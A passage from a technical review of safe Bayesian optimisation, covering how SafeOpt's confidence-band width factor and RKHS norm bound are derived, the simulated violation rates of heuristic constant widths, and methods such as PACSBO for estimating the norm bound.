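Later work lowered the Matérn exponent to d/(2ν + d), ignoring logarithmic factors. For smoothness ν = 5/2 and d = 2 parameters, the exponent falls from 0.55 to 0.29.

These rates omit constant factors, so a safety test can't use them. They also describe how the gain grows over long runs. For 30 measurements and six parameters, (ln t)^(d+1) is more than 5,000, but with the settings above the gain cannot exceed 69.

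Computing γ_t exactly is no easier, because finding the most informative set of inputs is NP-hard. Srinivas and colleagues instead bound it using a greedy procedure that always picks the most uncertain input. This procedure achieves at least 63% of the maximum, so dividing its total by 0.63 gives an upper bound on γ_t. The posterior variance does not depend on the measured values, so a user can run the procedure before taking any measurements. The band based on the determinant does not need γ_t, because its noise term uses only the posterior variances that the algorithm has already computed.

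### How the bound became narrower

The first bound of this kind was the 2010 one by Srinivas and colleagues. With B as a bound on the norm itself, its width factor is

β_t = √( 2B² + 300 γ_t ln³(t/δ) )

Sui and colleagues adopted this bound for SafeOpt in 2015, with B bounding the squared norm. The 2010 theorem assumes that the noise never exceeds √λ in size. Its proof already contains the Cauchy–Schwarz step that covers all inputs at once, but it controls the noise with an inequality for sums of bounded random steps, applied separately at every t with an allowed failure probability of δ/t² each time. The factor 300 and the cubed logarithm come from this part of the proof.

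The self-normalised approach came from research on linear models. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) proved such a bound for regression with finitely many features, removing the need to handle each step separately. Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis extended the result to infinite-dimensional spaces, including the RKHS, but researchers working on kernels mostly overlooked this extension.

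Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, derived a self-normalised bound for kernels independently of the thesis:

β_t = B + R √( 2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

It removed the factor 300 and the cubed logarithm, which makes the band narrower by a factor of roughly ln^{3/2} t, and it replaced bounded noise with sub-Gaussian noise. Most later theorems about SafeOpt rely on this version. It still contains γ_t, and it requires λ to be at least 1, which is large for a model whose prior variance is also 1. *Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) gave a bound that does not require λ to equal the noise variance, and extended it to algorithms that adjust λ during the run.

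In 2021, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe replaced the maximum information gain with the determinant for the inputs actually measured. Their bound also allows λ below 1. In their 2024 paper on SafeOpt, Fiedler and colleagues write that the resulting bands are often not much wider than the heuristic ones practitioners use.

Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, drew attention to the bound in Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis and gave it a simpler proof. Chowdhury and Gopalan had argued that the usual averaging argument fails in infinite dimensions, and had replaced it with a more complicated one that averages twice. Whitehouse and colleagues applied the usual argument in finitely many dimensions and then let the number of dimensions grow. The result holds for every fixed λ > 0 and leads to the width factor at the start of this section. For λ below 1, that factor agrees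 with the 2021 formula.

The formula for the bound in the 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues appears to contain a misprint. It has 2 ln(det(I + K_t/λ)/δ) under the root, where the determinant should have an exponent of ½. The next equation in the paper is correct only with that exponent, and Whitehouse and colleagues include the exponent in their inequality. Using the printed formula cannot make the algorithm unsafe, because the determinant is at least 1 and the band is therefore wider. In the next example, the printed formula would give a half-width of 1.42 instead of 1.37.

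### The bands after one measurement

Suppose B = 10, δ = 0.01, the prior variance is 1, the safety threshold is h = 0, and the noise never exceeds 0.1 in absolute value, so all the theorems apply with R = 0.1. SafeOpt measures its only seed input once and gets y = 1. The table gives the band at that input, and its last column gives the number of readings of 1 at that input that would raise the lower bound to at least 0.

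| Band | λ | β | Half-width | Lower bound | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, 2010 | 0.01 | 454 | 45 | −44 | about 100,000 or more |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017 | 1 | 10.3 | 7.3 | −6.8 | at least 110 |
| Determinant of the measured inputs | 0.01 | 13.7 | 1.37 | −0.37 | 2 |
| Constant β = 2 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1 |

The 2010 figure uses γ_2 = 4.62, the value if D contains two nearly unrelated inputs. The readings in the first two rows are minimums because they use the smallest possible γ_t.

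Only the constant β = 2 lets the search expand immediately. With the other three bands, the GP's lower bound at the seed is negative. The seed stays certified with a lower bound of exactly 0, which leaves no margin for certifying a neighbour. With the 2010 band, an engineer would have to repeat the seed experiment about 100,000 times before trying anything new. Sui and colleagues noted in 2015 that overly conservative bounds slow the algorithm considerably, and Fiedler and colleagues add that they can prevent exploration completely.

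Most of the improvement from 7.3 to 1.37 comes from the smaller λ rather than the determinant, since the determinant formula also gives 7.3 when λ = 1. A larger λ makes the model treat its data as noisier. At λ = 1, a single reading of 1 moves the posterior mean only to 0.5 and leaves a standard deviation of 0.71. That standard deviation times B makes up nearly all of the half-width.

A smaller λ narrows the band at the seed even more, and the theorem holds for any λ fixed in advance, even one far below the true noise variance. With λ = 0.0001, the half-width at the seed is 0.53 and the lower bound is 0.47, so one reading would certify the seed with some margin. But β rises to 53, because the noise term contains R/√λ, and the band becomes very wide away from the seed, where σ is larger. Direct certification reaches only about 0.016 length scales, compared with 0.46 for β = 2. Under the squared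 exponential kernel, a norm of at most 10 limits the slope to 10 per length scale, so the Lipschitz rule can use the lower bound of 0.47 to certify inputs up to 0.047 length scales away. With this λ, neither method reaches the nearest neighbour on the quadrotor's grid, which is 0.14 length scales away.

### Why B cannot be dropped

One might suspect that B, like the factor 300, is only a by-product of the proof. A simple example shows that it isn't. Take two inputs x_1 and x with covariance 0.9 and prior variance 1, and let the measurement at x_1 be noise-free. The standard deviation at x is then √(1 − 0.9²) = 0.436. Consider the function

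f = −(B/0.436) · (k(·, x) − 0.9 k(·, x_1))

The function has norm exactly B. It is zero at x_1, so the engineer reads 0 and the posterior mean is 0 everywhere. At x it equals −0.436 B, exactly B standard deviations below the mean. If B = 10, its value there is −4.36, and any band with β below 10 excludes it.

The same construction works for any number of measured inputs. Among the functions of norm at most B that are zero at all of them, one has the value −B σ_t(x) at x. This dip does not affect the data, so no statistical method can detect it, and only the assumed bound on the norm limits its depth.

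Allowing for noise in the model barely changes this at unmeasured inputs. With λ = 0.01 and a covariance of 0.9, the largest possible bias is still 98% of B σ_t(x). At the measured input it is only 10%, so the usual formula overstates the bias there. The exact bias bound from the beginning of the section reduces the half-width in the table from 1.37 to 0.47. That would make the lower bound at the seed positive without changing λ, but the band would no longer be a fixed multiple of the standard deviation.

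Even this sharper band could not certify the neighbouring grid point, and with B = 10 no valid band could. Suppose the engineer knows exactly that f(x_1) = 1. A function of norm 10 can still fall to 0 within about 0.10 length scales, and the neighbour is 0.14 length scales away. The previous section's robot had a score that dropped from 1 to 0 between neighbouring gain settings, and the smallest norm that fits those two scores is 7.09. Any band that is valid for all functions of norm up to 10 must therefore allow for that drop. With β = 2, SafeOpt expands at once because its band excludes such functions, and the expansion is unsafe if the machine's score function is one of them.

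Better inequalities can therefore narrow the band only by a limited amount. In the table, B accounts for 10 of the 13.7 in the determinant bound. A smaller B would narrow it more, but the guarantee requires B to be at least the norm of f.

### Is the information-gain term necessary?

The noise term, the other part of the width factor, grows during the run because the information gain grows. It need not grow if the measurements are planned in advance. To cover 2,500 inputs and 30 steps with δ = 0.01, it is then enough to divide δ among them, which gives a noise term of 5.7 when R/√λ = 1. If the algorithm chooses inputs as it goes, the noise term under the self-normalised bound can be as large as 12.2. With B = 10, the width factor is 15.7 in the first case and at most 22.2 in the second. This difference is moderate, but it becomes large in long runs with rough kernels, for which γ_t grows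 as a power of t.

For GP-UCB, the difference determines whether the theory guarantees convergence. The standard analysis bounds the algorithm's total shortfall after N steps by order β_N √(N γ_N). If β_N grows like √γ_N, the bound becomes order γ_N √N. With a Matérn kernel whose smoothness is at most half the number of parameters, this bound grows at least as fast as N, so it no longer shows that the average shortfall goes to zero.

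SafeOpt's convergence theorem has a similar weakness. The number of steps t* depends on β_t² γ_t, which now grows like γ_t². For the Matérn kernel with smoothness 5/2, γ_t² grows more slowly than t only if there are fewer than five parameters. With five or more, t* exists only because the grid is finite, and it may be extremely large. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this rate, but SafeOpt certifies fewer inputs as safe when the band is wider.

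In 2021, Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi formally posed the question of how fast the width factor must grow when the algorithm chooses its inputs sequentially. They expected that a term depending on the number of parameters and the logarithm of the number of measurements could replace √γ_t. They pointed out that other algorithms already avoid the problem by choosing each batch of inputs without looking at the readings within it. These algorithms can then use the narrower band for planned measurements, provided that they start a fresh GP for each batch. SafeOpt could do the same while its safe set stays fixed, for example by choosing inputs according to their posterior standard deviation alone. However, it would have to discard the data from earlier batches, which is a serious loss when each measurement is a flight or a session with a patient.

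Whitehouse and colleagues solved part of the convergence problem in 2023 without removing the term. They showed that GP-UCB converges for Matérn kernels if λ increases with the planned length of the run, which reduces the information gain. The same year, Tor Lattimore proved that the term is unavoidable in a continuous-time version of the problem. His proof did not cover separate measurements, but his simulations suggested the same result for them.

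Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, supply a proof for separate measurements. Their preprint shows that, for one specially constructed kernel, every valid width factor must grow at least in proportion to

B + (R/√λ) √γ_t

The kernel is the sum of a linear kernel in one input, a, and a kernel for periodic functions of a second input, b. The true function is f(a, b) = −B·a. The measurements visit equally spaced values of b in 20 passes, and at each one a is set to a weighted combination of the noise in earlier readings. The regression then fits part of the noise as an upward slope in a. With probability at least 6/11, the error at the point a = 1, b = 0, which is fixed before the data arrive, is at least a constant times σ_t times the expression above.

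The previous section's rule of repeating a measurement only after a low reading had a similar effect, but the error there was limited, whereas here it keeps growing relative to σ_t. The sign of the slope error is also dangerous, because the model overestimates f where f is lowest.

The result rules out a formula for the band's width that grows only logarithmically with the number of measurements and is valid for every kernel and every way of choosing inputs. It does not show that SafeOpt's own choices produce such errors, because the proof chooses inputs by using the true function to recover the noise from the readings, which SafeOpt cannot do. The proportionality constant is unspecified, so the theorem gives no minimum width for a run of 30 or 300 measurements.

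Hu and Simchi-Levi leave the question open for Matérn and squared exponential kernels on their own, which SafeOpt users normally choose. A narrower band may be valid for these kernels, but until someone proves that it is, a user who wants the guarantee has to include the information-gain term.

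## What happens when the band is too narrow or too wide

A valid width factor β contains the norm bound B and a noise term that grows with the information gain. Most SafeOpt users compute neither and set β to a small constant. In the main simulation study of this practice, SafeOpt with β = 2 evaluated an unsafe input in about 4% of runs on average, and in 29% of runs on the worst of 100 functions. Computing β from the theorem removed the violations, but nearly a third of the runs then never started.

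### Constants in published implementations

In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues listed the values that well-known implementations use:

- β = 2: the quadrotor experiments of Berkenkamp and colleagues, and a 2016 method by Turchetta and colleagues for exploring an environment with finitely many states.
- β = 3: GoSafe, and a tracking controller by Helwa and colleagues (2019).
- β = 4: GoSafeOpt.

Fiedler and colleagues knew of no implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that computed β from a theorem. In their 2025 summary, they suggest that this is because the 2010 bound has large constants and the 2017 bound is difficult to evaluate.

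The determinant bound has neither problem, but practice has changed little since it appeared. In *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025) write that all the applications they know of use a heuristic instead of the norm bound. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) uses SafeOpt-MC and describes β as a hyperparameter that controls the confidence level.

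Theoretical work is still more careful about the width of the band. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives frequentist intervals that hold under noise the usual theorems do not cover. The theorems in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) assume valid widths, but the algorithm takes the widths as an input, so the user still has to find them.

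The theorem covers a constant β only if β is at least the function's norm plus a noise term. With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.01 and R = 0.1, the noise term is already 3.7 after one measurement, so a β of 2 or 3 is too small for any function, even one that is zero everywhere. At that point, a β of 4 allows a norm of up to 0.3. If the real noise is ten times smaller than the model assumes, the noise term falls to 0.37, and a β of 2 allows a norm of up to about 1.6. The theorem gives a sufficient width, so a narrower band may still contain a particular function.

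The norm of f depends on the kernel's prior variance and length scale, so two experiments with the same β can have very different safety margins. Readers cannot tell from β alone how cautious a search was.

### How often a band with β = 2 misses the function

Fiedler and colleagues first tested the band without running SafeOpt. They generated 100 functions from the RKHS of a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.14. Each was a sum of randomly chosen basis functions with random weights, rescaled to an RKHS norm of exactly 10. For each function, they generated 10,000 data sets of 100 measurements at random inputs between 0 and 1, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. The regression used the correct kernel and noise variance. They counted a data set as a failure if the function left the band with β = 2 anywhere on a fine grid.

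On average, the band failed on 2,727 of each function's 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882 between functions. If every function had the same failure rate, the standard deviation would be only about 45. The observed value is close to the maximum possible with this average, about 4,450, which would require the band to fail on every data set for about 27 functions and on none for the other 73. Whether the band fails therefore depends mostly on the function and much less on the noise or on where the measurements happen to fall, so an engineer with an unfavourable machine could not expect a repeated experiment to come out better. With such a large spread and only 100 functions, the average failure rate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 20% to 35%.

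The paper's two versions describe this test differently. In the March 2024 preprint, Fiedler and colleagues sample the inputs on [0, 1] but check the band on [−2, 2]. Three quarters of the checked range contains no data, and some of it is 14 length scales from the nearest measurement. Far from the data, the band runs from −2 to 2, while a function of norm 10 can reach 10. If a function exceeds 2 there, the band would fail to contain it on all 10,000 data sets, which would explain why the counts are so extreme. The band would then fail mainly far from the data, where nobody would expect it to be informative.

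In the published version, the measurements and the check both cover [0, 1]. If so, the band misses the function even among dense data, with about 14 measurements per length scale, which is much stronger evidence against β = 2. But the published average and standard deviation are identical to those in the preprint. Two such different tests are unlikely to give the same figures, so either the preprint described the test wrongly or the published figures come from the older design. The code is public, so rerunning it could settle this. Until then, the 27% is good evidence that a band with β = 2 can fail for functions of norm 10, but weak evidence about how often it fails near the data.

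The band's failure rate differs from SafeOpt's accident rate because many of the band's errors never lead SafeOpt to certify and try an unsafe input. SafeOpt also collects its data differently, starting near the seed and measuring at the inputs it selects.

### How often SafeOpt then tries an unsafe input

In the second experiment, Fiedler and colleagues ran the original SafeOpt algorithm on 100 functions of norm 10, with 10,000 runs for each function and setting. As in the rest of the series, the functions had one variable on [0, 1] and each run had 20 steps, a typical number when each measurement requires a physical experiment. They set the safety threshold 0.2 standard deviations below each function's mean. They gave the algorithm a correct Lipschitz constant, 10% above the steepest slope they found on a fine grid.

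The four settings in the table differed only in the width factor. The first used β = 2, and the others used the β given by the determinant bound with δ = 0.01 and the stated value of B. The violation columns give the percentage of runs that tried at least one unsafe input. Final performance is the function's true value at the input the algorithm would recommend, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%.

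| Width factor | Runs with a violation, average over functions | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5, a quarter of the true norm | 0.859% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| B = 10, the true norm | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| B = 20, twice the true norm | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

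With β = 2, SafeOpt's average failure rate over all 100 functions is 3.95%, about a seventh of the 28.6% (2,862 violations in 10,000 runs) reported for one of them. The researchers selected that function because it produced many violations, but they explain this only in the appendix. The main text calls it "an RKHS function", so 28.6% is easy to misread as the typical rate.

The highest failure rate and the average are useful for different purposes. Under the theorem, the failure probability is at most δ for every function in the class, so a single function with a rate of 28.62% is enough to show that β = 2 does not guarantee δ = 0.01. Fiedler and colleagues defend their selection on these grounds, and add that with so many runs, chance cannot explain the high rate. The standard error is indeed less than half a percentage point. The average is the better estimate of the failure rate on a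 new function generated in the same way. The worst of 100 random functions is also not the worst in the class, and the band could fail more often on a function designed to defeat it.

In the row for B = 2.5, more than one run in eight on the worst function included an unsafe input, even though the average violation rate of 0.859% is below the permitted 1%. An audit that pooled all the runs would miss this.

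The large error in B led to fewer violations than β = 2 because β also contains the noise term, which widens the band even when B is too small. The amount of widening depends on the noise in these runs, which the paper leaves unclear. The section that introduces the worst function describes normal noise with standard deviation 0.1. The later experiments use uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01, while the model's noise variance stays at 0.01. After one measurement, β for B = 2.5 would be above 6 with the normal noise and about 2.9 with the uniform noise. If the noise was uniform, a band less than one and a half times as wide as the one for β = 2 would have removed almost four fifths of the violations.

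With the correct norm, no run violated the threshold. Each function had zero violations in 10,000 runs, which puts its failure rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, far less than the permitted 1%. This suggests that the band was wider than these functions needed. That is expected because the band has to cover every function of norm 10. A smaller B might have been just as safe for all 100 functions, but no values between 2.5 and 10 were tested, so the results don't show where the violations stop.

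### What a wide band costs

A band that is too wide never makes SafeOpt unsafe, but it can keep the search from leaving the seed. With the correct norm, 30.40% of runs never started, compared with 68.34% when the user overestimated the norm by a factor of two. For B = 10, the valid band is at least five times as wide as the one with β = 2, so the remark by Fiedler and colleagues that modern bands are rarely much wider than those from the usual heuristics does not hold in that case.

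Final performance falls much less, from 88.75% with β = 2 to 76.69% with B = 20, even though two thirds of the searches with B = 20 never started. This is probably because, in this series of experiments, the researchers picked each starting point at random from the safe interval around the function's maximum. A search that never leaves such a point can still score fairly high, and no unsafe region separates the start from the best input. An engineer who starts from a controller that flies stably but badly would miss a larger improvement if the search never started.

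The very narrow band, β = 2, produced 4.6 times as many violations as B = 2.5, with practically the same final performance. The trade-off between safety and performance appears only for wider bands, between B = 2.5 and B = 20. A method that certifies inputs without the band had no violations and the highest final performance, 90.90%, but it relies on a known Lipschitz constant and a known limit on the noise.

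### Real-β-SafeOpt

Real-β-SafeOpt is Fiedler and colleagues' name for the original SafeOpt algorithm with a properly computed width. It recomputes β from the determinant bound after each measurement. Computing determinants is slow for large data sets but easy for a search that makes a few dozen measurements. Both the algorithm and the bound already existed, so the researchers do not present this as a new technique. As far as they know, though, nobody had combined the two and tested the result.

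On the function where β = 2 led to 2,862 unsafe runs, Real-β-SafeOpt had none with B = 10 and 1,338 with B = 2.5. The computation is therefore only as reliable as the value of B the user supplies. The researchers knew the norm exactly because they built the simulated functions to have it, but an engineer has no established way to derive it from knowledge of a machine.

Guessing B is similar to guessing β directly, but it has some advantages. The formula adds the correct allowance for noise and widens it as the search gathers data. The assumption about the function is also stated, so others can examine it, whereas a user who sets β = 2 makes an assumption without stating it.

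### The case for a constant

Researchers have tuned real machines with constant widths and reported good results, as with the quadrotor (β = 2) and the pendulum (β = 3). Fiedler and colleagues accept that such successes show a constant can be a useful heuristic. Menn and colleagues likewise write that the heuristics lead to cautious exploration and may work well in practice. Their own method, which uses Lipschitz constants to certify inputs as safe, performed about as well as SafeOpt-MC in a simulation of a self-driving car's steering controller.

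A constant may work better on a machine than in the simulations because engineers often build caution into other settings. For instance, they may choose a short length scale or a large prior variance, both of which widen the band between measurements. They may also set the safety threshold well above the point at which damage begins. Wang and colleagues, who tuned an electric motor's speed controller, separate hard limits on signals such as the current from softer requirements on performance. They report no violation of the hard limit on the motor. The simulations make no such distinction and count an input just below the threshold the same as one far below it.

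However, Menn and colleagues mention an earlier study that tuned a single parameter of a race car with safe Bayesian optimisation and reported some safety violations. The successes are also too few to establish a low failure rate. If each search had a 3.95% chance of trying an unsafe input, ten independent searches would still all avoid violations about two times in three. With 95% confidence, it would take 75 searches without a violation to rule out a rate that high, and 299 to rule out a rate above 1%. Published results may also be biased towards successes, since a laboratory has less reason to write a paper about a search that damaged its robot.

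Fiedler and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would apply even if the safety record were perfect. A user who finds the constant by trial and error has to count the accidents during tuning. One who picks it arbitrarily, or from experience with other machines, has replaced the hard safety requirement with cautious optimisation. They argue that in either case the user is solving a different problem from SafeOpt's, so comparing performance with Real-β-SafeOpt has no clear meaning. They conclude that SafeOpt and its relatives, as people actually use them, behave cautiously but do not ensure hard safety.

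The objection is right about the guarantee, but the methods can still be compared. The table above compares them on the same functions, which is information a user needs to choose between them. Experience with other machines can also be evidence. Suppose a manufacturer has tuned 300 robots of the same model with β = 3 and has recorded no violation. That supports a failure rate below about 1% for the next robot of that model, without any assumption about norms. This rate describes the average robot and does not carry over to a new model or a new task. Somebody also had to accept an unknown risk for the first robots. That may be reasonable where a crash only damages a few replaceable parts, but a clinic could not justify it for its first patients.

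### From synthetic functions to real machines

The simulations show that a constant β can cause unsafe trials even when the algorithm has the correct kernel and length scale, a valid Lipschitz constant, and safe starting points. This result doesn't depend on how real machines behave, because the safety theorem is stated for every function in its class, and the simulated functions belong to that class.

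The violation rates, however, depend on choices the researchers had to make. They fixed the norm at 10, five times the largest norm that β = 2 could cover even without noise. With β = 2, there would have been far fewer violations for functions of norm 1, and probably more for functions of norm 50. Nobody knows which norm is typical for a quadrotor or a patient.

Results can also depend on how the test functions are generated, even when the functions have the same norm. Functions built from the RKHS basis, like those in the coverage test, look bumpier than weighted sums of kernels, according to Fiedler and colleagues, and they seem to be harder for the uncertainty bounds. Real-β-SafeOpt found slightly better inputs on the kernel sums. Both sets of functions had a norm of 10, and neither was drawn from real machines.

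The threshold also made the task difficult. If a function's values were roughly normally distributed, a threshold 0.2 standard deviations below the mean would make about 42% of the inputs unsafe. If a machine had only a few unsafe settings, all far from the seed, a 20-step search might never come near them.

Other features of the simulations were more favourable than real conditions. Engineers do not know the kernel that matches their machine or the steepest slope of the function, and a wrong kernel can make the band invalid whatever the value of β. Many implementations leave out the Lipschitz constant and rely on the band alone, a version the simulations did not test. So the 3.95% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the rate for real machines, and no available correction would turn it into an estimate of that rate.

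Simulated machines would be a better test than functions built from the kernel, because their scores come from physical equations and no one chooses the norm. Researchers can also repeat a search thousands of times in simulation, which no laboratory could do with hardware. Stenger and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmark problems for control a significant gap, and have begun TuneControl, a collection of simulated tuning tasks. If researchers ran SafeOpt on such tasks with β = 2, 3 and 4 and reported the violation rate for each task, users could at least see how often the usual constants fail on functions not designed to fit the model.

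## Finding a bound on the RKHS norm

Real-β-SafeOpt computes the noise term of the width factor from the data, but the user still has to supply the norm bound B. Several recent methods estimate the norm from measurements, but each replaces the bound with another assumption about the function. Some also need measurements from the whole domain, which a user who starts with a few safe inputs cannot take.

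### What a user would have to know

The RKHS norm has several exact formulas. One applies to finite sums of kernel functions, but it requires the coefficients of the sum, which nobody can measure on a machine. Most functions in the RKHS are also not finite sums.

The RKHS norm can also be computed as a limit over finer and finer grids. On a finite set of inputs, the squared norm is fᵀK⁻¹f, where the vector f holds the function's values at those inputs and K is the kernel matrix. As more inputs fill the domain, this number rises towards ‖f‖_k² if the function belongs to the RKHS, and grows without limit if it doesn't. This calculation requires exact function values everywhere, including at unsafe inputs, and a user who already had them would have no need for SafeOpt.

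Mercer's theorem gives a formula in terms of basis functions φ_1, φ_2, …, which depend on the kernel and the domain. Each has a positive weight s_j, and the weights shrink towards zero. If c_j is the coefficient of φ_j in f, then

‖f‖_k² = c_1²/s_1 + c_2²/s_2 + …

For the Brownian-motion kernel on the interval from 0 to 1, the basis functions are sine waves, and 1/s_j is (j − ½)²π². A first wave of amplitude 1.4 adds 2.5 to the squared norm, while a hundredth wave of amplitude 0.014 adds 9.8. To bound the sum, the user would need a limit on every coefficient, including infinitely many too small to notice in noisy readings. The Fourier integral for the norm similarly requires a limit at every frequency.

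Engineers are more likely to know a score's range and steepest slope, which for most kernels do not bound the norm. The Matérn kernel with smoothness 1/2, k(x, x') = exp(−|x − x'|/ℓ), is an exception if there is only one parameter. On an interval from a to b, its norm is

‖f‖_k² = ½ [ (1/ℓ) ∫ f(x)² dx + ℓ ∫ f'(x)² dx + f(a)² + f(b)² ]

If f stays between −1 and 1 and its slope is at most 2 per length scale, then over a range of five length scales the squared norm is at most ½(5 + 20 + 2) = 13.5. The user can therefore set B = 3.7 without any data.

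This B is valid but not very useful. With h = 0 and a noise-free reading of 1, the band certifies inputs only up to about 0.04 length scales away. The slope limit alone certifies inputs up to 0.5 length scales away, so converting it into a norm bound loses most of the information. With two or more parameters, even this kernel requires more than one derivative of f, and a slope limit no longer bounds the norm.

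The norm also depends on what f does in regions that the search is not allowed to visit. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, the state shrinks to about 0.00005 times its starting value if a = 0.9999, and grows to about 22,000 times its starting value if a = 1.0001. A score based on the state's distance from zero therefore changes enormously over a tiny change in a, which makes the score's norm very large. A bound B for the whole domain has to be large enough to allow for this change, even if the search never goes near it.

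### Why measurements give only a lower bound

Suppose the engineer has noise-free values of f at a set X of inputs. Many functions in the RKHS pass through these values, and one of them has the smallest norm. This minimum-norm interpolant, s_X, is the GP's posterior mean when λ = 0. The difference f − s_X is zero at every measured input, and in the RKHS it is orthogonal to s_X. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

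‖f‖_k² = ‖s_X‖_k² + ‖f − s_X‖_k²

The engineer can compute the first term on the right, and the norm of s_X is a lower bound on the norm of f. The second term is the squared norm of a function that is zero at every measured input, so the data don't limit its size. More measurements can raise the lower bound, but no finite number of them gives an upper bound.

For the robot whose score drops from 1 to 0 between neighbouring gain settings, the reading of 1 at the first setting gives a lower bound of 1 on the RKHS norm, and the reading of 0 at the second raises that bound to 7.09. If a score of 0 is unsafe, the engineer learns that B had to be at least 7.09 only after testing an unsafe setting, which B was supposed to prevent.

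Taking more measurements inside the safe region does not solve this. Under the Matérn kernel with smoothness 1/2, suppose f equals 1 on an interval one length scale long, then falls to 0 and stays there for the rest of a second length scale. If the engineer measures only the part where f equals 1, the lower bound on the norm never exceeds 1.22, however dense the measurements are. The norm of f over both length scales is 2.45 if the fall takes 0.1 length scales, and 7.1 if it takes 0.01.

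With noisy readings, even the lower bound is unreliable. Suppose f equals 1 at two inputs with correlation 0.99, so its norm on that pair is 1.00. Readings of 1.1 and 0.9 give an interpolant with norm 1.73, because fitting the noise requires a steep slope. The posterior mean with λ = 0.01 smooths the readings but still has norm 1.22.

An estimator can therefore produce an upper bound only by assuming something about f − s_X.

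### PACSBO: predicting the norm and testing the prediction

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, replace the unknown remainder f − s_X with simulated ones. PACSBO stands for probably approximately correct safe Bayesian optimisation. It extends SafeOpt with an estimate of B that it updates after every measurement:

1. Compute the norm of the posterior mean and a number that measures how densely the data cover the domain (one divided by the integral of σ_t²).
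2. Give the history of both numbers to a neural network, which predicts the norm of f.
3. Generate random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, and compute their norms.
4. Accept the prediction if it is at least the average of these norms plus a margin. Otherwise, generate more random functions, and if the prediction still fails, multiply it by a safety factor.

The researchers trained the network on SafeOpt runs with artificial functions with known norms. Each random function in step 3 is a sum of N kernel functions. Some are centred at the measured inputs and have coefficients chosen to fit the data. The others have random centres in the domain and random coefficients between −ā and ā. The user chooses N and ā.

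PACSBO assumes that ‖f‖_k is at most the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. Under this assumption, its theorem guarantees that an accepted value is at least ‖f‖_k with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability accounts only for the chance that a finite sample of random functions has an unusually low average norm, which the margin in step 4 allows for. With 5,000 functions and δ = 0.1, the margin is 1.7% of the gap between the largest and smallest possible norms, and generating more functions can shrink it further. But no amount of computation can check the assumption that the average norm is at least ‖f‖_k.

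With few measurements, that average depends mostly on the user's settings. If we ignore noise, the squared norm of each random function is ‖s_X‖_k² plus the squared norm of a random remainder. For a kernel with prior variance 1, the root-mean-square norm before any data is ā√(N/3), which is 5.8 for N = 100 and ā = 1. Tokmak and colleagues show an example with these settings in which the true norm is 1. The smallest acceptable B is 5.71 after 5 measurements, close to the 5.8 that the settings alone would give, and falls to 2.96 after 20 measurements and 1.71 after 50.

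PACSBO can therefore start from a small seed set, which had three inputs in the simulations. But at that stage, choosing N and ā amounts to choosing B. The paper acknowledges that the assumption can fail if f has a large norm, ā is too small and there are few measurements.

The researchers tested guesses that were too high and too low on functions of norm 2. With N = 100 and ā = 1, PACSBO explored faster than SafeOpt with B = 10. They then set ā to 0.04, for which the random functions have a typical norm of 0.23, and gave SafeOpt B = 0.4. SafeOpt tried unsafe inputs, while PACSBO remained safe because the neural network, to which the theorem does not apply, predicted a larger norm than the random functions suggested. PACSBO also tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, the rotating arm on which Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe, and had no failures in 15 samples.

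PACSBO also reduces B by estimating the norm locally. Restricting f to a smaller region can only lower its norm or leave it unchanged. On the flat stretch in the previous example, the norm was 1.22 instead of 2.45 or 7.1. PACSBO uses three regions: the convex hull of the measured inputs, that hull enlarged by 10%, and the whole domain. It estimates a norm for each, runs SafeOpt's selection in each, and measures the most uncertain of the three candidates. A local bound gives a narrower band where there are already data. But to expand the safe set beyond the hull, the algorithm needs a bound for a region that includes unmeasured inputs, and a sudden drop there would again be missing from the data.

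### Taking a high percentile of random norms

PACSBO has a theorem about the norm estimate but none about the safety of the search. In 2025, Tokmak and colleagues added one, and replaced the average with a high percentile of the random norms. At each step, their algorithm generates m random functions through the data and sorts their norms. It discards the r largest and sets B to the largest that remains. Here r is the largest number for which

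P[ a binomial variable with m trials and success probability α is at most r ] ≤ κ

They used m = 1,000, α = 0.1 and κ = 0.01, which gives r of about 78 and makes B roughly the 92nd percentile of the random norms. A neural network can raise B but not lower it.

The calculation comes from the scenario approach, a method for optimisation under random constraints. If ‖f‖_k were one more draw from the same distribution as the random norms, then with probability at least 1 − κ over the random functions, it would be at most B with probability at least 1 − α. The safety theorem combines this with the band's failure probability δ. With δ = 0.01, it guarantees that the search is safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. A user who wants a smaller failure probability can set α to 0.01. The algorithm then discards only the two largest norms instead of about 78, and the band becomes wider.

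The theorem assumes that, given the data, the true norm and the random norms are independent draws from the same distribution. In SafeOpt's setting, f is fixed, so its norm has no distribution. Tokmak and colleagues concede this, writing that the assumption implies access to nature's sampling procedure and that they are essentially in a Bayesian setting. They defend the assumption by arguing that any value of B also restricts the possible functions, and that their method can at least revise its value of B as data arrive.

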